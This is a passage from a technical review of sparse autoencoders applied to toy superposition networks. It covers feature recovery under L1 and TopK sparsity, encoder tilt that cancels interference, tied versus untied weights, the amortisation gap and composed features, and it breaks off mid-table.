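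Chanin and Garriga-Alonso review some older theorems that cover only complete dictionaries, which have as many directions as dimensions and so involve no superposition. Wu and Yu (2018) allow more directions than dimensions. They show that an L1 objective identifies the dictionary locally, meaning among nearby alternatives, if the number of active features is at most of order $1/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the coherence. This allows more active features than the $1/\mu$ limit in the last section, but it is still almost no help for antipodal pairs, where $\mu = 1$.

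In the toy network's hidden layer, $h$ lies on the ray from the origin through $w_i$ whenever feature $i$ fires alone. When several features fire, their values vary continuously, so their sum has zero probability of landing on any particular ray. The exception is an antipodal pair, whose sum stays on the line the two directions share. The rays along the true directions are therefore the only ones that contain a positive share of the samples, so we can identify those directions if every feature sometimes fires alone, no two directions are the same, and the activations contain no noise. In the network that Bal used for the SAE experiments, with 22 represented features at $p = 0.05$, about 37% of samples lie on one of these rays.

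The argument does not hold for features that never fire alone. A commenter on *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* raised a related objection, that the SAE's training data contained no information about the feature basis the experimenters had chosen.

Even with identifiable directions, an SAE may fail to learn them, because its loss can be lower elsewhere or training can get stuck.

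### Dead latents and resampling

Training often gets stuck when a latent stops firing. If a latent is zero on every sample, its gradient from the reconstruction error is also zero, so gradient descent cannot reactivate it. An SAE with five latents for five features then permanently misses one feature.

The remaining latents can reconstruct a feature whose own latent is missing. In the pentagon, if the latent for feature 2 is dead, the latents for features 1 and 3 can together reconstruct $w_2$, with a higher L1 penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the reconstruction of $w_2$ is too short by 0.16, compared with 0.05 if feature 2 has its own latent. Both shortfalls vanish as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so the missing direction no longer shows up in the reconstruction error.

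McDougall's *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)*, a set of teaching notebooks for the AI safety training programme ARENA, applies a remedy called resampling to toy networks. In its animation, every SAE eventually represents all five features that its toy network learned. McDougall notes in the comments that the SAE exercises give all features equal importance, so they don't test whether an SAE finds features with short columns.

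Bricken and colleagues' remedy is to reinitialise, at intervals during training, any latents that have not fired for thousands of steps. For each one, they draw a sample at random, favouring samples on which the SAE has a high loss. They scale the sample to length 1 and use it as the latent's new decoder direction, with a shorter copy as its encoder direction.

Resampling works especially well on a toy hidden layer because the high-loss samples are often ones where a feature without a latent fires. If that feature fires alone, the rescaled sample is exactly its true direction, so the latent starts there. With five features at $p = 0.05$, a feature is alone on 81% of the samples where it fires. With Bal's 22 represented features, it is alone on 34%, so a resampled latent would more often start on a mixture.

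Bal instead gave latents that had been silent for some time a second training objective, which was to reconstruct whatever the active latents had left over. These SAEs also had 128 latents for 22 features, so they could lose many latents without missing a feature.

### L1 and TopK on the same hidden layer

In a July 2026 preprint, Bal compared L1 and TopK SAEs on the hidden layer of this 22-feature network, using three seeds per setting. The last column gives the share of the 22 features that passed the unsigned 0.90 threshold.

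| SAE | L0 | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, $\lambda = 0.003$ | 14.7 | 0.00309 | 15% ± 6 |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 10.7 | 0.00334 | 23% ± 10 |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.03$ | 7.9 | 0.00515 | 27% ± 7 |
| L1, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 4.4 | 0.01427 | 77% ± 11 |
| TopK, $k = 13$ | 12.9 | 0.00031 | 11% ± 6 |
| TopK, $k = 9$ | 9.0 | 0.00060 | 23% ± 7 |
| TopK, $k = 6$ | 6.0 | 0.00166 | 53% ± 13 |
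| TopK, $k = 4$ | 4.0 | 0.01064 | 100% ± 0 |

The TopK SAE with $k = 4$ found all 22 features on every seed. With $k = 13$ it reconstructed the activations 34 times more accurately but matched only 11% of the features, the same share that the earlier estimate gives for 128 random directions. The L1 SAE with the smallest penalty did barely better than chance.

Bal calls the last column "recovery precision", but it is closer to recall, because it counts how many features have a matching latent and ignores the latents that match nothing. The score can therefore be perfect even if a hundred or so latents point in arbitrary directions. It can also be perfect when matched latents fail to fire, as Bal later found in intervention tests.

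The hidden layer has only eight dimensions, which probably explains much of the failure at high L0. An SAE can use two latents for each of eight perpendicular axes, one for each sign, with each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction. For any $h$, at most eight of these 16 latents fire, and they reconstruct it exactly. This works for any rotation of the axes, so an SAE that can use eight latents per sample can reach zero reconstruction error without any decoder direction matching a feature. In Bal's runs, the four settings with L0 above 8 recovered between 11% and 23% of the features.

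A fixed $k$ of 4 rules this solution out and leaves enough latents for the active features on all but 0.4% of samples. Every L0 that Bal tested, including this one, was well above the average of 1.1 active features. But that average is the wrong target for a fixed $k$, because $k = 1$ would leave too few latents on 30% of samples and $k = 2$ on about 9%. Bal did not train SAEs with $k$ below 4, so the best setting for this network is unknown.

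The repeat mentioned earlier did not reproduce the 11% for $k = 13$. Its SAE matched 18 of the 22 features, or 82%, although the three seeds had varied by only six percentage points. Bal says the repeat used a fully deterministic training procedure and arrived at different weights. Many dictionaries may have nearly the same loss at this L0, so that small changes in training can determine which one the SAE learns. Recovery succeeded at $k = 4$ both times, so that finding is more reliable, but it is still unclear how badly recovery fails at $k = 13$.

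### Why shrinkage leaves the directions alone

At an L0 of about 4, TopK beat L1 on both reconstruction and recovery. Bal attributes TopK's better reconstruction to shrinkage in the L1 SAE. The re-fitting test described earlier supports this, since it raised the L1 SAE's activations but left the TopK SAE's average activation almost unchanged.

The re-fitting kept the decoder fixed, so every cosine similarity stayed the same. The test therefore does not explain why the L1 SAE missed about a quarter of the features.

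The regression argument also suggests that shrinkage should not change the directions of the decoder columns. If a latent has the right direction, its shrunken activation still depends only on $x_i$, so with independent features its best column still points along $w_i$. The unit-length constraint stops the decoder from compensating for the low activations with longer columns, so the error stays in the magnitudes.

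A more likely reason for the missing features is that the penalty also changes which latents fire. Suppose two features with perpendicular unit-length directions are both on at value 1. The penalty is about $2\lambda$ if each feature uses its own latent, but only $1.41\lambda$ if a single latent points halfway between them. An SAE with 128 latents has room for many such directions. Bal did not check whether the L1 SAEs had learned them.

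### When too few latents are active

Bal's SAEs all had more active latents than active features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also study SAEs with fewer active latents than active features. They use synthetic data with mostly orthogonal features, so overlap between directions cannot explain the errors. Their main SAE design is BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch, so the number of active latents can vary between samples and L0 need not be a whole number.

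Their smallest dataset has five features in 20 dimensions, each on 40% of the time, for an average of two active features. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with each other. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five directions. At an L0 of 1.8, the researchers started the SAE at the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a positive component of feature 0, or a negative one when the correlations were negative.

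The correct solution is unstable because tilting a decoder column slightly can lower the expected error. When features $i$ and $j$ are both on, with values $x_i$ and $x_j$, but only latent $i$ is allowed to fire, tilting column $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards feature $j$ lets the reconstruction include part of feature $j$. This reduces the squared error by about $2\varepsilon x_i x_j$. On samples where feature $j$ is off, or where its own latent fires, the tilt adds an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the reduction is larger than the added error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this to prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error when some samples have more than $k$ active features. The proof covers SAEs with tied weights and no biases, trained on orthogonal features.

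The proof implies a positive tilt whenever features occur together, so it doesn't explain the negative components, or a further run in which the mixing disappeared when the features were uncorrelated. The offset probably explains both. It already supplies the average of whatever the latents leave out, so column $i$ includes only the part of feature $j$ that varies with latent $i$. That part is positive, negative or zero, depending on the correlation.

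Ordinary TopK should do worse here. It often sets latent $j$ to zero because latent $i$ is larger on the same sample, which makes the two latents dependent even when the features are independent. A toy network with independent features should therefore show some mixing if $k$ is too small.

On a larger dataset, with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions and 11 active on average, SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the true directions. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, while at 18 many were still correct. The failure at 18 is milder than the one in Bal's first runs at $k = 13$, probably because 50 orthogonal features span 50 dimensions, so 18 active latents are far too few for the solution with arbitrary axes.

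Errors from too high an L0 were also easier to fix than errors from too low an L0. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE ended up with the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty settings.

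In one run with superposition, the researchers placed the 50 features in 40 dimensions, so each overlapped slightly with many others. They report only the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, a measure they propose for finding the right L0 when the true features are unknown. Mixing a shared feature into many decoder directions makes them more alike, which raises the average. In this run, the average was again lowest at roughly the correct L0. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the SAEs recovered the true directions.

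The measure is also unsuitable for small toy networks with strong overlaps. The true directions of a pentagon have an average absolute cosine of 0.56. Five decoder directions along two perpendicular lines, three on one and two on the other, would score better, at 0.40, although most of them would be wrong.

### Reconstruction error as a guide to recovery

In Bal's table, every reduction in reconstruction error within a method came with a lower recovery rate. Among SAEs with similar L0, lower error only sometimes came with better recovery. At an L0 of about 4, the TopK SAE had both the lower error and the better recovery. At an L0 of 13 to 15, the TopK SAE's error was a tenth of the L1 SAE's, but both recovered about as many features as random directions would.

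Too low an L0 also lets an SAE with mixed directions reconstruct the data better than one with the true directions. On the dataset with 50 features in 100 dimensions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true directions and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed directions. Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and on such a plot the SAE with the true directions would show higher error at every L0 below the true L0.

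Reconstruction error can be lower for a wrong dictionary than for the correct one when the SAE has too few active latents, and it can be the same for both when the number of active latents reaches the hidden dimension. Bal's network has 1.1 active features on average and eight hidden dimensions, so these limits are close together.

On a toy hidden layer, an experimenter can check for this by fixing the decoder at the true directions, training only the encoder, and comparing the resulting error with that of a fully trained SAE at the same L0. The encoder needs training because projecting onto each $w_i$ would let interference through and make the true dictionary look worse than it is. If the fully trained SAE still had the lower error, its advantage would have to come from decoder directions that differ from the true ones.

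## Encoder directions: how they tilt to cancel interference

The decoder only has to write each feature's true direction $w_i$, but the encoder has to detect the feature while others are active. The hidden vector's projection onto the encoder direction $e_i$ must therefore depend only on feature $i$. If the true directions overlap, projecting onto $w_i$ doesn't achieve this, because every active feature whose direction overlaps with $w_i$ changes the result. Tilting $e_i$ from $w_i$ away from those overlapping directions can reduce this interference.

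The worked examples in this section are our own calculations, not published results. They use true directions of length 1 and leave out the shared offset $a$.

### Two features 60 degrees apart

Let $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.5, 0.866)$. An encoder along $w_1$ computes $w_1 \cdot h = x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$, so feature 2 alone makes latent 1 fire at half strength. The encoder $e_1 = (1, -0.577)$ has inner product 1 with $w_1$ and $0.5 - 0.577 \times 0.866 = 0$ with $w_2$, so it returns $x_1$ whatever the value of $x_2$.

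The encoder direction for feature 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.866 with $w_1$, an angle of 30 degrees. An experimenter who applied the usual 0.90 threshold to encoder directions would reject this perfect detector. The encoder for feature 2 is $(0, 1.155)$, which tilts 30 degrees the other way. The two encoder directions are therefore 120 degrees apart, although the features are only 60 degrees apart.

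A negative bias can also keep latent 1 off when only feature 2 is on, but this has a drawback. The table shows the activation of latent 1 on four samples.

| Encoder for latent 1 | Feature 1 at 1 | Feature 1 at 0.4 | Feature 2 at 1 | Both at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| $w_1$, no bias | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| $2w_1$, bias $-1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $(1, -0.577)$, no bias | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

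The bias in the third row removes the false activation, but the latent then doesn't activate on weak values of its own feature, and its activation doubles when both features are on. Only the tilted encoder gives the correct activation on all four samples.

For two features at an angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees, the cancelling encoder tilts by $90° - \theta$ from the true direction. Its cosine with that direction is $\sin\theta$ and its length is $1/\sin\theta$. For features 30 degrees apart, the cosine is 0.5 and the length is 2. In real activations, the extra length also amplifies any noise in $h$.

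### The best linear compromise

Exact cancellation for every feature is impossible when there are more features ($n$) than dimensions ($m$). It would require $e_i \cdot w_j$ to be 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so the $n \times n$ matrix with these entries would be the identity, which has rank $n$. But this matrix is the product of an $n \times m$ matrix and an $m \times n$ matrix, so its rank is at most $m$, which is less than $n$.

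We can still look for the encoder that lets the least of it through. Fix $e \cdot w_i = 1$, so that the encoder reads feature $i$ at full strength. Then

$$e \cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (e \cdot w_j)\, x_j.$$

If the features are independent and $x_j$ has variance $v_j$, the variance of this reading is

$$v_i + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j\,(e \cdot w_j)^2 = e^\top C e, \qquad C = \sum_j v_j\, w_j w_j^\top,$$

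where $C$ is the covariance matrix of $h$. The term $v_i$ doesn't depend on $e$, so minimising the total variance also minimises the interference. Minimising $e^\top C e$ with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint gives $Ce = \mu w_i$, and therefore

$$e_i = \frac{C^{-1} w_i}{w_i^\top C^{-1} w_i}.$$

The denominator only sets the length, so the encoder direction is $C^{-1} w_i$. This is the true direction $w_i$ with its components shrunk along the directions in which $h$ varies most. A linear regression that predicts $x_i$ from $h$ gives the same direction, because the covariance between $x_i$ and $h$ is $v_i w_i$. The best linear encoder therefore predicts each feature from $h$, while the best decoder predicts $h$ from the features.

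With two features in two dimensions, the formula gives the exact cancelling encoder from the last example, whatever the two variances are. By the same formula, no tilt is needed if and only if $w_i$ is an eigenvector of $C$, meaning that $C w_i$ is a multiple of $w_i$.

### Why nothing tilts in an even pentagon

For the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, $\sum_j w_j w_j^\top = 2.5\,I$. If all five features have the same variance $v$, then $C = 2.5\,v\,I$, so the best linear encoder direction, $C^{-1} w_i$, points along $w_i$ and doesn't tilt.

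The encoder for feature 1 stays along $w_1$ even though it picks up interference with variance $1.5\,v$, more than the variance of the signal itself. Cancelling feature 2 would tilt the encoder 18 degrees one way, and cancelling feature 5 would tilt it 18 degrees the other way, so the two tilts balance. The tilts for the two distant features also balance, at 54 degrees each.

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) describes how, in general, each set of active features has its own ideal encoder, which cancels the interference among exactly those features. An SAE uses one encoder for all samples, so it can only approximate these ideal encoders jointly. In the even pentagon, the compromise is $w_i$ itself.

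When some features vary more than others, the best encoder directions can tilt away from the features' own directions. Suppose feature 2 has ten times the variance of the others, with the directions unchanged. Then $C = v\,(2.5\,I + 9\,w_2 w_2^\top)$, and the best encoder for feature 1 points along $w_1 - 0.242\,w_2$, which is 14 degrees from $w_1$ (a cosine of 0.97). Its response to feature 2 falls from 0.309 to 0.073, while its response to feature 5, on the other side, rises from 0.309 to 0.545. The total interference falls from $2.36\,v$ to $1.70\,v$.

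This gain is modest for such a large imbalance. If inputs are uniform when on, a tenfold difference in variance means, for example, that feature 2 fires on 10.8% of samples and the others on 1%. Even if the variance of feature 2 grew without limit, the tilt would only approach 18 degrees, a cosine of 0.95. A trained network would probably need even less tilt, because Elhage and colleagues found that the other directions move away from a feature that fires more often.

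### What the ReLU, the bias and the sparsity penalty change

The formula treats positive and negative interference alike, which is wrong for an encoder with a ReLU. Suppose the feature with ten times the variance is feature 3, at 144 degrees from feature 1. The formula then tilts the encoder for feature 1 by 37 degrees to make its response to feature 3 less negative. The tilted encoder's response to feature 2 is 1.03, so latent 1 would fire slightly more strongly for feature 2 than for its own feature.

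That is a bad tradeoff, because the ReLU already keeps latent 1 off when feature 3 is on alone. The negative response matters only when features 1 and 3 are on together. We should therefore expect encoders in a ReLU SAE to tilt mostly away from neighbours with positive overlaps, and to tilt less than the formula predicts in response to negative ones.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that a ReLU latent always activates on a half-space, meaning all the inputs on one side of a flat boundary. In the pentagon, no line through the origin has feature 1 on one side and both of its neighbours on the other. To exclude both neighbours, the SAE has to move the boundary away from the origin with a negative bias, and the latent then misses values of feature 1 that are too weak to cross it. Tilting can't avoid this loss, because turning the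 boundary away from one neighbour turns it towards the other.

A TopK encoder keeps only the $k$ latents with the highest scores. Suppose two features are 60 degrees apart and the encoder directions are not tilted. When only feature 2 is active, latent 1 gets a score of 0.5 and latent 2 gets a score of 1. If $k = 1$, the encoder keeps only latent 2, so no tilt or bias is necessary. If $k = 2$, it keeps both, and the false activation of latent 1 stays in the reconstruction. Experimenters usually set $k$ above the typical number of active features, so the tilt can still help in a TopK SAE.

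The bias also matters less once TopK has chosen the latents. Costa and Tolooshams show that, for tied weights of unit length, the best bias cancels the interference only on average over the samples where the latent fires. For our two features at $p = 0.05$, feature 2 adds 0.0125 on average to the reading of feature 1, so the best bias is about $-0.0125$. A ReLU SAE with the same untilted encoder would need a bias of $-0.5$ to keep latent 1 off whenever only feature 2 is on.

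The L1 penalty can also tilt the encoder directions. Its gradient with respect to $e_i$ is proportional to the average of $h - a$ over the samples on which latent $i$ fires. If the latent fires only for feature $i$, and the offset absorbs the average contribution of the other features, this average points along $w_i$, and the penalty shortens $e_i$ without turning it. If the latent also fires for feature 2, the average has a component along $w_2$, and gradient descent pushes $e_i$ away from $w_2$.

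### Evidence from language models

Bricken and colleagues noticed the tilt in the SAEs they trained on a one-layer language model. When several features had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were offset in a way that reduced crosstalk. Their example is a group of three features for different kinds of base64 text (binary data written as letters and digits). The encoder directions of these features were also similar, but tilted further apart than their decoder directions.

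The calculation predicts this for features with large positive overlaps. But Bricken and colleagues give no angles for the three features, and they say they did not run rigorous ablations of their changes to the standard autoencoder, including untied weights.

Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model and reported, in a comment published with their paper, that the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. The values had one peak near 0.5 and another near 0.75. Nanda interprets the encoder as the best direction to project onto when detecting a feature amid interference from similar ones, and the decoder as an approximation to the feature's true direction.

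The formula could produce a tilt this large. For any $w_i$, the angle between $w_i$ and $C^{-1} w_i$ can reach 60 degrees only if $h$ varies at least 14 times as much along one direction as along another. A language model's activations are probably at least that uneven.

An encoder direction that has a low cosine with its decoder direction isn't necessarily cancelling interference. More than half of Nanda's latents fired on fewer than one sample in 10,000. These rare latents shared almost the same encoder direction but had different decoder directions. Nanda left them out of the median and could not explain their shared direction. One reader suggested that the penalty was pushing their encoders to stop them firing while the reconstruction error shaped their decoders, so nothing would align the two directions.

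Costa and Tolooshams provide more direct evidence, because they measured how strongly each encoder responds to the decoder directions of other latents. They trained four SAE designs on the small language model Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and a sparsity setting of 40. In untied SAEs, pairs of latents that often fired strongly together tended to have decoder directions with positive overlap, but the response of one latent's encoder to the other's decoder direction stayed close to zero. The 60-degree example has the same pattern, with $w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0.5$ but $e_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$.

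Even this result compares the encoder with directions that the SAE learned. If a decoder direction is wrong, an encoder that cancels it may be removing the wrong thing. On a toy hidden layer, the true directions are known, so an experimenter can use them to compute $e_i \cdot w_j$. The experimenter can also compute $C$ and compare each trained encoder with the prediction $C^{-1} w_i$. No one appears to have published this comparison.

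### Why toy networks may show little tilt

The usual toy networks may be a poor place to look for this tilt. In an online discussion, an ARENA exercise author remarked that toy models are often too symmetric and too simple for untied weights to be useful. Tying the weights can then fix many of the problems SAEs have on these models.

The formula supports this. Features that are equally important and fire equally often tend to form the regular groups described earlier, each in its own orthogonal subspace. Within each subspace, $C$ acts as a multiple of the identity. The multiple can differ between groups, but every $w_i$ is still an eigenvector of $C$, so the best linear encoder doesn't tilt.

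*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui et al., 2025) derives the exact form of the best SAE for pairs and polygons, and the result agrees with this. This SAE recovers the features by applying the transpose of the toy network's own weights, followed by the activation function. The features in superposition come out too small, and those that suffer more interference shrink more. So the lack of tilt in these arrangements doesn't mean that the encoder's readings are accurate.

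Another reason is probably how the toy network reads its own hidden layer. Its output, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, is an SAE encoder with directions $e_i = w_i$, so training shaped the columns of $W$ to make an untilted readout work well. A language model uses different weights to write a feature and to read it, so it isn't under the same pressure to arrange its features for untilted readouts.

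A toy network is more likely to show tilt if its features differ in how often they fire, or if their directions are arranged irregularly. Bal's trained network, which represents 22 features of decreasing importance, may be such a network. A clearer test would be to fix an irregular $W$ by hand and give a few features much higher firing probabilities, so that the predicted angles are large enough to measure.

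### Tied or untied weights

Some arguments for tied weights are about ease of interpretation. A tied SAE adds back along the same direction that it detects. Ablation is also straightforward, because subtracting $f_i d_i$ from $h$ in a tied SAE with unit-length directions and no bias sets latent $i$ to exactly zero. In an untied SAE this holds only if $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$, which is true of the cancelling encoder in the 60-degree example but might not be true of a trained encoder.

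An untied encoder extracts a feature with a single dot product, just as a tied encoder does, so the argument that a layer of the network might read features this way does not favor tying. In the 60-degree example, $e_1$ is $\tfrac{4}{3}w_1 - \tfrac{2}{3}w_2$, so the encoder subtracts part of the projection onto feature 2 from the projection onto feature 1. A later layer could do the same with its own weights.

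A stronger objection from sceptics of untied weights is that the evidence for untying is ambiguous. Bricken and colleagues and Nanda both observed that trained encoder and decoder directions differ, and took this as a reason to leave the weights untied. But the same difference would appear if an SAE used the extra freedom to reach a sparser solution with wrong latents, as happens in absorption, for which tying is one proposed cure.

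In the same online discussion, a participant asked for a pattern of feature firing that an untied SAE represents correctly and a tied one doesn't. The ARENA author had no specific example, but the two features 60 degrees apart provide one.

Consider a tied SAE with two latents, unit-length directions and no bias. If both decoder directions are correct, feature 1 alone at value 1 activates latent 1 at 1 and latent 2 at 0.5. The reconstruction is $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2$, with a squared error of 0.25. When both features are at 1, both latents activate at 1.5 and the squared error is 0.75.

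The tied SAE can remove all of this error by making its two directions perpendicular, because two perpendicular directions reconstruct every point in the plane. With a small L1 penalty, the best pair is $d_1 = w_1$ and $d_2 = (0, 1)$, or its mirror image. The second direction has a cosine of 0.866 with $w_2$, below the 0.90 threshold. The first matches $w_1$ exactly, but latent 1 still fires at half strength whenever feature 2 is on alone. When the penalty is small, adding a bias doesn't let the correct directions match the perpendicular pair, because a constant can't cancel interference that varies with $x_2$.

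An untied SAE also reaches zero error with the true directions, and its total activation is lower: the tied solution needs 18% more on average. The L1 penalty therefore leads the untied SAE to the true directions. Tying the weights rules out the encoder needed to reach zero error with those directions.

Costa and Tolooshams found the same pressure in their language-model SAEs. With tied, unit-length weights and no bias, the decoder directions of latents that often fired strongly together stayed nearly orthogonal. They prove that, to first order, a small gradient step can't increase the squared overlap between the directions of two active latents. The pressure applies only to latents that fire together, so the full set of decoder directions need not become more orthogonal. In their runs, the total squared overlap across the full set rose during training. Some positive overlaps between co-active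 latents remained when they allowed a bias, an adjustable encoder length or untied weights.

A tied SAE can therefore misrepresent a hidden layer whose true directions overlap. The size of the error depends on how often the overlapping features fire and whether a symmetrical arrangement cancels their effects. When the features form a regular pentagon, tying doesn't make the encoder directions worse, because the best linear encoder already points along $w_i$. Untied weights are better for features with large, uneven overlaps, provided the experimenter checks what the latents respond to.

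*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses tied initialisation as a compromise: each latent starts with the same encoder and decoder direction, and training can then separate them. The paper also penalises large weights. If the decoder directions have unit length, this penalty affects only the encoder, and it should reduce the tilt, because encoders that tilt to cancel interference are longer than untilted ones.

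With a squared penalty, the linear compromise becomes

$$e_i \propto (C + \kappa I)^{-1} w_i,$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. Noise of variance $\kappa$ in every hidden dimension would have the same effect. In the 60-degree example, if $\kappa$ equals the variance of one feature, the tilt falls from 30 degrees to 14. The encoder is then less sensitive to noise but cancels less of the interference.

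### The limit of a one-layer encoder

Even with untied weights, an SAE's encoder is just one linear map followed by one nonlinearity. Older sparse coding methods solve an optimisation problem for each sample to find the sparse code that best explains it. An SAE instead learns one function for all samples, which is called amortisation. The resulting loss of accuracy is the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse code for every sample.

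*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-layer encoder can't meet this standard under superposition if two or more features can be active together. The proof, which follows in this report's notation, extends the rank argument above to encoders with a ReLU.

Suppose an encoder is exact on every sample with one or two active features. When only feature $i$ is on, latent $i$ must return $x_i$ at every value, so $e_i \cdot w_i = 1$ and the bias is zero. When only feature $j$ is on, latent $i$ must return zero, and the ReLU ensures this as long as $e_i \cdot w_j \leq 0$. But when both are on, the latent returns $x_i + (e_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j$, which equals $x_i$ only if $e_i \cdot w_j = 0$. This holds for every pair, so the table of products must again be the identity matrix, which has a higher rank than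 the hidden layer's dimension allows.

The theorem is about the worst case, and O'Neill and colleagues note that it doesn't contradict earlier results in which a one-layer encoder succeeds with high probability on typical data. The theorem also assumes that the projection preserves enough information for some method to recover every sparse sample.

How much this matters for a toy network depends on how its features are arranged. For antipodal pairs, an untilted encoder with no bias returns $x_1 - x_2$ or zero, and no other method can do better, because $h$ contains only the difference. In the pentagon, a one-layer encoder is inexact even when only one feature is on, since it can't exclude both neighbours without a bias. When neighbours 1 and 2 are both on at 1, an untilted encoder without a bias returns 1.31 for each, while a search for the smallest total activation that reproduces $h$ would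 return 1 for each. When features 1 and 3 are on together, a better encoder doesn't help, because the information is missing from $h$.

To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active on each sample. By the rough scale used earlier, 8 dimensions is only 1.6 times $k\ln(n/k)$, so this setup is harder than Bal's network. They compared the SAE with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), whose encoder has an extra hidden layer, and with methods that optimise the activations separately for each sample. Their main score is the average absolute correlation between each true feature and its matched latent.

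| What the method was given | Result |
|---|---|
| True activations as training targets | The widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder |
| True directions as a fixed decoder | The MLP scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and optimising each sample scored highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE, and the MLP was only slightly ahead of it |

The middle row is the most informative about encoders because every method used the correct decoder, so the SAE's lower score there can't be due to wrong decoder directions. When the methods had to learn the directions too, the MLP and sparse coding both matched the true directions about 10% better than the SAE, so a limited encoder can also lead to a worse decoder.

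A larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features produced a slightly wider gap between the SAE and the MLPs when the true activations were the training targets. In the smaller experiments, sparse coding had the greatest advantage at sizes where compressed sensing theory predicts recovery is possible. This fits the distinction in the pentagon between information the encoder fails to extract and information $h$ doesn't contain.

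The sizes of these gaps may not carry over to a toy network's hidden layer. O'Neill and colleagues drew the feature values from a normal distribution, so about half were negative, but a ReLU latent can't be negative. Sparse coding can use negative values, which may explain part of its advantage. The comparison with the MLP is fairer, because its output passes through the same kind of nonlinearity as the SAE's.

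Their main experiments also left out biases. In a separate test, adding a bias made no significant difference to the SAE, whereas Bricken and colleagues found biases quite important on their toy problems. The signs of the feature values may explain the disagreement. Normally distributed values average zero, so they create no constant offset for a bias to remove. The non-negative inputs of the standard toy network do create an offset unless the feature directions balance, and they also produce positive interference from neighbouring features, which a bias can suppress.

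Iterative encoders avoid the theorem by using more than one step. The encoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) finds the latent whose direction best matches the hidden vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what remains. In the pentagon, if only feature 1 is on, the first step removes $x_1 w_1$ and leaves nothing, so the neighbours never fire. If features 1 and 2 are both on at 1, two steps give 1.31 and 0.90, which is closer to the true values than the one-layer reading but still not exact. Each step is a projection, but the procedure as a whole is nonlinear because what remains after each subtraction depends on which latent the encoder chose.

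Bricken and colleagues preferred the weaker encoder partly because it scales easily to billions of samples. They also worried that an iterative method might recover from the activations features that the language model can't access. O'Neill and colleagues consider the restriction to a weaker encoder excessive. They trained SAEs and MLP encoders on GPT-2 and had GPT-4o explain 500 latents from each, then tested whether the explanations predicted when the latents fired. The median score was 0.83 for the MLP and about 0.6 for the SAE. The result shows that a stronger encoder need not produce less interpretable latents, but it doesn't show whether GPT-2 uses the features that the MLP found.

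A toy network can illustrate this worry because its readout is known and has only one layer. In the pentagon setting given earlier, with $|w|^2 = 1.447$ and $b = -0.447$, the network outputs 1.447 for each of features 1 and 2 when both equal 1. Sparse coding on the same hidden vector returns the correct value of 1 for both. Here, sparse coding describes what the hidden layer contains better than it describes what the network does with it.

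## Features that occur together: composed directions and absorption

The examples so far have mostly used features that fire independently, but many real features don't. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, and a red triangle is both red and a triangle. If two features often fire together, an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by using one latent for the combination, even when the two directions are at right angles and don't interfere.

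### Features that always come in pairs

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained the standard toy network on four features in two sets, which we can think of as colours and shapes. Exactly one feature from each set is on in every sample, either $x_1$ or $x_2$ and either $y_1$ or $y_2$. The four combinations are equally likely, and the values are uniform between 0 and 1.

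With two hidden dimensions, the network stored $x_1$ and $x_2$ as an antipodal pair on one line, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ as another pair at right angles to it. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are never active together, the collisions that usually make an antipodal pair lossy don't occur. The arrangement surprised the researchers because each feature is active in half of all samples, which is far from sparse.

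The researchers then trained SAEs with four latents on this hidden layer. They varied the L1 coefficient and the learning rate by a factor of 100 each, with five runs per setting. In one dataset the two active features always had equal values, and in the other their values were independent. On both, the SAEs mostly learned diagonal directions, each representing a combination of features such as $x_1$ with $y_1$. A diagonal has a cosine of 0.71 with each of its two features, so it counts as a match for neither. In the equal-values example shown in detail, only one of five SAEs found any true feature direction. With independent values, almost every setting gave clean diagonals.

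The L1 penalty explains this. Both sets of directions can reconstruct every sample exactly, but for active values $a$ and $b$, the total activation is $a + b$ for latents along the true directions and $\sqrt2\,\max(a, b)$ for latents along the diagonals. The table gives the average totals we calculated for true directions of length 1.

| Sample | True directions | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
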